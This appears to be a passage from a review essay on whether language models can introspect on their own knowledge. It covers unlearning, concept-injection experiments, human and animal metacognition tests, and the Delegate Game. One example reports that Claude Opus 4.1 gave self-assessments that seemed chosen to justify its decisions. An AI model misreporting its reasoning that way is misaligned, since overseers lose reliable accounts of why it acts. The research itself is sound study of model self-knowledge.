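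The margin and answer probabilities measure how firmly a model holds an answer, not whether the model can report that it knows the answer. In *CaseEdit* (2025), a model's probability moved to a new answer after researchers edited one fact, then became less concentrated on that answer as they made more edits. Such edits are meant to change that probability, so the first shift is not evidence of self-knowledge.

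### Removing facts

Researchers can also remove a fact from a model and check whether the model then says it doesn't know the answer. Existing methods for making models forget don't reliably produce this response. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, warns that a model may replace a forgotten answer with an invented one, or refuse to answer while the knowledge remains intact. The paper's method therefore trains a model to forget and to admit ignorance as two separate goals.

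*Confess What You Know* (2026) gives an example of the same problem. It applies several forgetting methods to a model that had learned about an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Most of the resulting models repeated the fact the methods were meant to remove, one made up a different fact, and only one expressed uncertainty. The example covers a single question, so it can't show how common each outcome is.

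Results from a model trained to admit ignorance are also hard to interpret. If the model was trained to refuse questions about a particular author, it could learn to refuse whenever it saw the name, without detecting that anything was missing from its memory. A more informative test would be to delete a fact from a model without training it to respond to the gap, then ask whether it knows the fact.

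### Familiar names

Familiarity with a name belongs partly to the question side and partly to the model side. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues found features inside language models that respond to names the model recognises, and others that respond to names it doesn't. According to Brzezinka's summary of their work in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), changing these features affects whether the model refuses or hallucinates. Recognition is therefore a real state of the model that influences its behaviour, but it largely tracks fame, which is question-side information.

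Brzezinka tested four Polish language models on lists of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each list had 42 famous names, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the models answered a question about a name, their activations separated the famous names from the obscure ones with AUROCs from 0.96 to 1.00. But Brzezinka had sorted the names without using the models and had applied the same labels to every model, so a person who knew Polish sport and culture could have scored just as well.

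Recognising a name also did not guarantee a correct answer. The smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet under strict grading it did not describe any of the 42 famous athletes correctly on all five attempts. The largest model did so for 19. In a typical mistake, a model identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won. Among the famous athletes, a probe for correct answers reached 0.93 in the largest model, but results were inconsistent across models.

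The models hardly used their familiarity signal to decide whether to answer. In 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found a related problem in Llama 3 8B. The model answered correctly for 5% of the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 52% of the most popular. For another 14% of the most popular subjects, it gave wrong answers based on things it associated with the subject. Its internal representation of the subject was about as strong in these cases as when it answered correctly, so a familiarity signal would miss many of these errors.

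How well fame predicts knowledge also depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what share of the recorded facts about a subject each model could produce. For GPT-5.4, the share rose from 24% for the least popular subjects to 39% for the most popular. For Llama 4 Scout, it was about 8% for both groups. A subject's fame would therefore help an observer predict how much GPT-5.4 knows about it, but would be almost no help with Llama 4 Scout.

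Researchers could separate familiarity from fame by teaching one model, but not a second, about an invented person. Only the first model would be familiar with the name, and nobody could tell which model that was from the question alone. If the familiarity signal rose only in the first model, it would be private in that sense, but it would still reflect familiarity with the name, not knowledge of any particular fact about the person.

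### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change a model's activations while it runs. Lindsey (2026) did this with several versions of Anthropic's Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the vector to its activations on some trials but not others, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

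The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so it can't reveal whether one has taken place. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because the injected vector makes the model more likely to write the word, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Counting only the successes as "yes" gives an AUROC of 0.60, which is lower than most of the probe results for correctness, but none of it comes from the question. Failures were often odd. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

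Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and not to rest on the model inferring that state from its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just put the state into words. For example, a model disposed to say "love" might answer that it is thinking about love without having detected any thought. Lindsey tests this last requirement only indirectly, by asking whether the model detects a thought before it names one.

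An injection might also just make the model say "yes" more often. Lindsey found no such increase on unrelated questions whose answer was "no". *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a wider set of controls for the same purpose, including questions whose answer is always "yes" and questions of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Among coherent responses, Qwen3-235B reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Its wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. It guessed "apple" in 74.8% of the 4,733 cases where it named a specific wrong concept.

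They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then guess. A second experiment supports this: putting the concept's name into the model's earlier reply raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and the rate of detection by up to 11.4. The model still never reported an injection when there was none. A correct name may therefore often come from the vector's effect on word choice.

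Lederman and Mahowald's controls also make the detection results less clear. In many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to report a thought in another model as in itself. Even in a layer where this didn't happen, Qwen claimed in 29% of its coherent responses at one injection strength to feel as though it had hands. It reported its own injection more often than that, so they still see evidence of detection in that layer. But ordinary yes-or-no questions had revealed little of this bias, so such questions are a weak control on their own.

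*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found largely separate mechanisms for detecting and naming an injected concept in Gemma 3 27B. Some features react to many kinds of injection and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. The paper also found that refusal training hides some of the model's ability to detect injections. Removing a direction linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. A low report rate can therefore underestimate what a model can detect.

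Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided yes-or-no answers by asking where the injection was. They either added a concept vector at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text or made no change, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written. Average accuracy on trials with an injection was 54% for Qwen3 4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

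A general tendency to say "yes" can't produce the right position. Accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size, so the models were not simply reacting to the size of the change. However, Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate, so the results probably overstate accuracy for concepts in general. Llama was also less reliable when nothing had changed; it correctly answered "none" only 63% of the time.

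### From injected concepts to missing facts

These experiments are good evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state when the text contains no clues to that state. But an injection is a large, artificial disturbance, while a missing fact adds nothing unusual to the model's activations. Models routinely process questions about obscure people, so failing to find a birth year may look much like normal operation. A mechanism could therefore detect disturbances well and still be useless for telling which birth years the model has stored.

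*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared injected concepts that Gemma usually detected with those it usually missed. The direction between the two groups made words such as "facts" and "knowledge" more likely at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. The paper suggests that this direction reflects something like confidence. If so, the model's reports of injections may draw partly on a signal that it also uses when judging what it knows. But the paper did not test whether the direction tracks the facts that Gemma has stored, and the direction accounts for only part of the detection.

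Knowledge insertion tests this more directly, because it changes what a model has stored without changing the question. The results so far are mixed. Llama's answers became more stable when it learned the relevant facts, but the small Qwen model that learned about invented events could barely report which of them it knew.

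## Behavioural tests in people, animals and language models

Behavioural tests do not require access to a model's weights or activations, unlike tests that teach the model a fact or inject a concept. Researchers ask a question and observe whether the subject makes a sensible choice, such as declining when it is likely to be wrong. Psychologists have tested people and animals this way for decades, and they had to deal with question-side shortcuts long before anyone probed a language model.

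### Feelings of knowing

Someone who can't recall the capital of Chile may still feel sure of recognising it in a list. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) tested whether this feeling predicts a person's results better than statistics about other people do.

In their experiments, 168 students answered general-knowledge questions until each had missed a set number, between 12 and 21. The students then compared the missed questions in pairs, choosing the one whose answer they thought they were more likely to recognise, and the researchers used these choices to rank the questions. A final test measured what the students knew about the answers they had missed. Two groups picked the answer from four or eight options. A third group saw each answer for one second and later tried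 to recall it, and a fourth tried to identify each answer as it flashed on a screen for increasing lengths of time.

The researchers predicted each student's results from three rankings of the missed questions:

- the student's own feeling of knowing
- the average feeling of knowing of other people who had failed to recall the answer
- the question's difficulty, measured by how many people in an earlier study had recalled the answer.

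They scored each ranking with a correlation called gamma, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Halving gamma and adding 0.5 gives the share of untied pairs in the right order, so the last column here is comparable to an AUROC.

| Predictor | Average gamma | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 0.64 |
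| Other people's feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Nelson and colleagues found that how hard most people find a question predicted these students' results better than the students themselves did. This advantage was significant only in the two multiple-choice groups, though, and there was no difference in the group that relearned the answers.

Careless ranking doesn't explain why the students' rankings predicted less well than difficulty did. When two of the groups repeated some of their comparisons, they made the same choice 83% of the time, and most of the choices that changed were between questions ranked next to each other. Difficulty was still the better predictor for questions ranked further apart.

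The students' feeling of knowing provided information beyond question difficulty. Among multiple-choice questions of about equal difficulty, it had a gamma of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the small remaining differences in difficulty. Difficulty also added information, with a gamma of 0.28 among questions that a student had ranked equally. Like the students' feeling of knowing, the TriviaQA probe that lost to a text predictor may have added information despite being the weaker predictor.

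That extra information need not come from inspecting one's memory. Nelson and colleagues count as privileged any knowledge that other people might not happen to have, such as a student's memory of taking a geography course. That student could rank capital cities above film trivia for the same reason that the topic predictor ranks science above history. Anyone with the student's school record could do the same.

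The students' own feelings also predicted their results better than the average of other people's feelings did. In the comparison described earlier, by contrast, the average judgement of 20 language models predicted one model's correctness better than that model's own stated confidence did. But people share misleading impressions too. A student's feelings of knowing agreed more closely with other people's feelings (0.41) than with the student's own results (0.28).

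In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), each of 106 people tried to answer questions and then predicted which of the missed answers they would recognise. An observer who had watched the attempts made the same predictions, and so did a judge who knew almost nothing about the person. People predicted their own results best, followed by observers and then judges.

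Observers could see whether the person had given a wrong answer or none, how long they took before giving up, and how plausible a wrong answer was. Participants' own predictions were related to the same three cues. An observer can therefore detect some of what a person seems to know privately, just as a text classifier could detect rushed answers to Kirin's logic puzzles.

### Animals that decline hard trials

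Animals can't report a feeling of knowing, so researchers let them decline a trial and check whether they decline the ones they would have failed. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) discusses the first such experiment, published in 1995. A dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to classify.

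The dolphin may have known when it was unsure. But difficulty depended entirely on pitch, so the dolphin could instead have learned that tones in a certain range seldom brought a reward. Hampton calls such a mechanism public, because an onlooker who heard the tones could also use their pitch to predict the dolphin's mistakes. Testing the dolphin on a new range of pitches would help distinguish the two explanations.

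Hampton describes two further explanations that do not require introspection. An animal may hesitate on hard trials and learn to decline whenever it has hesitated. Or the responses may compete, so that the dolphin is more likely to press the third paddle when neither of the first two attracts it strongly.

A 2001 experiment by Hampton avoids most of these problems. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining earned a guaranteed but less attractive one. The monkeys chose before seeing the test, so they could not react to their own hesitation over it, and the option to decline did not compete with any answer. They were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. They also declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always when the experimenter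 had shown no picture.

Hampton tentatively concludes, by elimination, that introspection is the most likely explanation. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes, while the evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear. They add that people may rely on external cues to judge their own knowledge, so a test that disqualifies every animal that uses such cues may be too strict. Opt-out tests also cannot show whether an animal declines because it knows it is uncertain or only because uncertainty makes it anxious.

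### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted these tests to 17 language models released between early 2024 and August 2025. Each model first took a baseline test, which supplied the correctness labels. In the Delegate Game, it then saw the questions again and could either answer each one or hand it to a teammate. The aim was for the two of them to get as many right as possible. The prompt began with 50 other questions, marked to show which ones the teammate had got right, so that the model could judge the teammate's ability.

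Language models are trained on so much human writing that they can guess how sure a typical person would be about a question, and they could express the same confidence without using any internal state of their own. Ackerman reasoned that giving models a teammate with a different pattern of successes and failures would make them less likely to take this shortcut.

The game used two sets of questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. One consisted of 447 questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The other was a sample of 500 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ackerman controlled for these surface cues:

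| Cue | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Scientific domain | GPQA |
| Difficulty as rated by people | GPQA |
| Topic | SimpleQA |
| Type of answer, such as a number | SimpleQA |
| Length of the question | Both |
| Share of characters that are not letters | Both |
| The model's guess at how many educated people would know the answer | Both, but only for models that reveal their token probabilities |

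To obtain the last cue, Ackerman asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. The model chose among seven ranges, from "less than 5%" to "more than 80%". Ackerman then averaged the midpoints of the ranges, weighting each by the probability the model gave to that range.

### Partial correlation

A model that keeps the easy questions and delegates the hard ones will tend to keep the ones it can answer, even if it judges difficulty only from the wording. Partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related once a third has been taken into account. If *x* is the decision to answer, *y* is correctness in the baseline test and *z* is how easy the question is, then

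*r*_xy·z = (*r*_xy − *r*_xz *r*_yz) / √[(1 − *r*_xz²)(1 − *r*_yz²)]

Suppose the decision has a correlation of 0.40 with correctness and 0.60 with easiness, and correctness has a correlation of 0.50 with easiness. The partial correlation is

(0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.10 / 0.69 = 0.14

Easiness alone would have produced a correlation of 0.30 between decision and correctness, which leaves only a small part of the 0.40 unexplained. With several cues, the method predicts the decision from all the cues, predicts correctness from the same cues, and correlates the errors of the two predictions. This resembles the residualisation that removed the effect of prompt length from hidden states, but it adjusts the model's behaviour instead.

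### How closely decisions followed knowledge

Many models had a statistically significant partial correlation between answering and correctness, and newer models generally did better. But the highest correlation on any question set was 0.3, and few models had a significant result on all four sets. Results were no better on factual questions than on reasoning questions.

Correctness may be too strict a standard, because a model can act sensibly on its uncertainty and still be wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's baseline answer, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the options. The partial correlation between entropy and the model's decision reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This analysis covers only multiple-choice questions and models whose probabilities are available.

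Part of the gap between the two results comes from the models' answer probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.75. Even a model that closely followed its own uncertainty would often have delegated the wrong questions. Some labels were also out of date, because the models departed from their baseline answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer during the game.

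The surface cues predicted delegation about as well as correctness or entropy did, and often better. However, nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with a model delegating more of a type of question on which it did relatively well. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these.

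Ackerman also checked whether delegation helped the team. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team outscored its stronger member working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Even a gain like this doesn't require self-knowledge. The model in the science and history example gets 90% of science questions and 30% of history questions right. With a teammate who got 60% of both right, it could delegate all the history questions, and the team would score 75%, 15 points more than either alone.

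A model's explanations of its decisions did not reliably show how it had made them. In one set of examples, Claude Opus 4.1 estimated its teammate's score at 36% or 38%, when the true figure was 40%. It had no information about its own score, but estimated it at 22%, 36% or 64% in different responses. It sometimes seemed to choose a figure that justified its decision.

### Competing answers in the game

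The main version of the game has the same weakness as the dolphin experiment. A model chooses between the answer options and a token that means "delegate", so it may delegate only because no answer option has a high probability. The decision would still depend on the model's own state, but without the model monitoring that state.

Ackerman's solution, similar to the one in the monkey experiment, was another version of the game in which the model first outputs only its decision to answer or delegate, then sees the question again if it chose to answer. Among a few models that had done well in the main game, the partial correlations with entropy shrank but generally did not disappear, so competition between responses is at most part of the explanation.

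### Stated confidence and surface cues

Ackerman also tried the simpler method of asking models how confident they were, using eight ranges from "less than 5%" to "more than 90%", and compared the replies with decisions in the game. Compared with game decisions, stated confidence was in most cases more closely related to the surface cues and less closely related to entropy. A confidence report may reflect how hard the question looks more than how certain the model is of its answer.

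Some of this difference may come from the wording of the prompts. Ackerman asked about the model's own confidence and about educated people's chances in almost the same words, and both times asked for a letter that stood for a percentage range. That similarity alone might lead a model to give similar replies, and its guess about educated people was one of the surface cues.

A simpler game avoids this problem. The model could pass instead of delegating, and it gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. Passing was more closely related to the model's guess about educated people than delegating was, with an AUROC 0.07 higher. The model makes a decision in both games, so a shared percentage scale can't explain the difference. Having a teammate seems to reduce the model's use of apparent difficulty but not eliminate it.

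### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other test measures whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test, but not its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. A model that can anticipate its answer should avoid repeating it. In the control, the model is told that its response was lost in transmission and that it should choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than in the control, but at best only about half as often as they should have. A model could also change its answer by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or behaving more erratically. On both multiple-choice sets, only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 changed their answers in a way that none of these strategies could explain. This is evidence that they could anticipate their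 answers, but not that the information was private, since another model might often have guessed the same answers from the questions.

### Cues that the controls miss

The controls are weakest for the most positive result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its largest gain on SimpleQA, which has no human difficulty ratings, and the token probabilities that Ackerman needed for the guess about educated people are not available for Claude models. The remaining controls are topic, answer type, length and the share of non-letters, none of which would show that a question about a famous footballer is easier than a question about an obscure one.

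As with AQE, an imperfect measure of difficulty leaves some of its effect behind. Suppose a model has no self-knowledge and decides purely on apparent difficulty. As in the earlier example, true easiness has a correlation of 0.60 with its decisions and 0.50 with its correctness, so decisions and correctness have a correlation of 0.30. If researchers could measure easiness perfectly, the partial correlation would be zero. If their measure has a correlation of only 0.70 with true easiness, it comes out at

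(0.30 − 0.42 × 0.35) / √[(1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.35²)] = 0.18

That is more than half of the highest value in the Delegate Game.

Ackerman acknowledges that some cues may remain, and that developers may have trained models to know which types of question they are good at. Such training is unlikely to cover obscure facts, and the models did just as well on those. But a model doesn't need this training to recognise that a fact is obscure.

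### Controls that remove too much

Controls can also hide self-knowledge. When a model guesses how many educated people would know an answer, it may base the guess on its own knowledge and assume that others know roughly the same things. Controlling for the guess would then remove some of the private signal that researchers want to detect. Ratings by people avoid this problem because they don't draw on the model's knowledge.

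In their experiment on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs with the options in different orders. They treat this score as a property of the question, but it also depends on what GPT-4o knows. If the model has never stored a fact, its score on that question will be low for that reason. Controlling for the score therefore removes part of what a test of GPT-4o's self-knowledge should measure.

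Confidence remained by far the strongest predictor of abstention, so this control did not hide the effect. But the weakness of the difficulty score as a predictor raises some doubt about whether the model knew what it knew. The score measures how reliably GPT-4o can answer each question, so a model with that knowledge should have abstained more on questions with low scores. Yet the score alone explained very little of the variation in abstention (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.019, compared with 0.106 for confidence).

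GPT-4o also gained little from abstaining. It declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its answer probabilities. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, declining the same number of questions, starting with those it was least confident about, would have raised accuracy to about 94%. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o could have been judging whether the options looked right instead of whether it knew the answer.

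### Reluctance to delegate

A model might be able to tell that it doesn't know an answer and still not hand over the question. Some models in the Delegate Game rarely delegated even when the teammate had got every earlier question right. OpenAI's models were especially unlikely to delegate, and Ackerman suggests that this tendency, probably a result of their training, may explain GPT-5's weak results.

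A habit of rarely delegating also limits how high the correlation between answering and correctness can go. Suppose a model would get half of the questions right and delegates only 10% of them, all of which it would have got wrong. The correlation is still only 0.33. Two yes-or-no measures can have a correlation of 1 only if "yes" is equally common in both. A low correlation can therefore mean that a model can't tell what it knows, or that it can tell but rarely acts on that knowledge by delegating.

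This makes it risky to rank models by their partial correlations. An AUROC based on the probability a model assigns to delegating would be less affected, because it measures how the model orders the questions, not how many it delegates. Varying the reward for delegating could also help. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar when they told models to abstain below a stated confidence level and varied that level. GPT-4o abstained more as the required level rose, but it was very cautious. When it was 80% confident, it still abstained half the time even if the required level was only about 46%.

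### Experiments published in 2026

The newest model Ackerman tested dates from August 2025, and later experiments have changed both the test and the models. Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and one model each from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer, and also calculated confidence from its token probabilities. The ratings were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, the ratings helped predict when the model would abstain, even after accounting for the token probabilities.

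So something in the ratings influenced the decision, but it does not seem to have been extra information about correctness. In Gemma, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence, the probe's estimate of correctness no longer helped predict abstention. They conclude that confidence drives the decision to abstain, rather than privileged access to whether the answer is right. But they also suggest that language models can detect some errors using information that their answer probabilities don't capture.

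*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) applies a test used with rodents, in which an animal judges a mixture of smells and then either waits for a possible reward or gives up and starts again. A language model first answers a question and rates its confidence. It then sees its answer again and decides whether to send it to an imaginary user or say that it doesn't know. The ratings were more closely related to this decision than to whether the answer was right, which agrees with the results for stated confidence in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. This relationship doesn't show that the ratings reflect a private state, because a question that looks hard could lower both the rating and the willingness to commit.

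Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, including some newer than Ackerman's, to estimate their own accuracy. The questions were multiple-choice and covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at only 0.04 with their accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned each model together with a probe that estimated its accuracy before it answered. On topics left out of the training, the correlation rose to 0.73. The researchers had also switched from stated confidence to the probe's estimates, so training may not account for all of the increase.

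The researchers compared the trained estimates with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency is how concentrated its answers are, whether or not they are right:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

where *H* is the entropy of the answer and *M* is the number of options. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

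For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On new types of arithmetic, which were much closer to the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across models, the estimates followed consistency from early in training and on all kinds of questions, but followed accuracy only later and only on questions similar to the training questions.

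This affects how to interpret the strongest result from the Delegate Game, because the entropy that Ackerman used is an inverse measure of consistency. A model whose decisions follow entropy can detect when it is uncertain between options, but it will keep a question that it consistently gets wrong. The estimates that followed accuracy would catch such mistakes, but they followed it only on questions close to the training data. The models may therefore have learned which kinds of question they get wrong, as the topic predictor does, without detecting anything about the particular fact.
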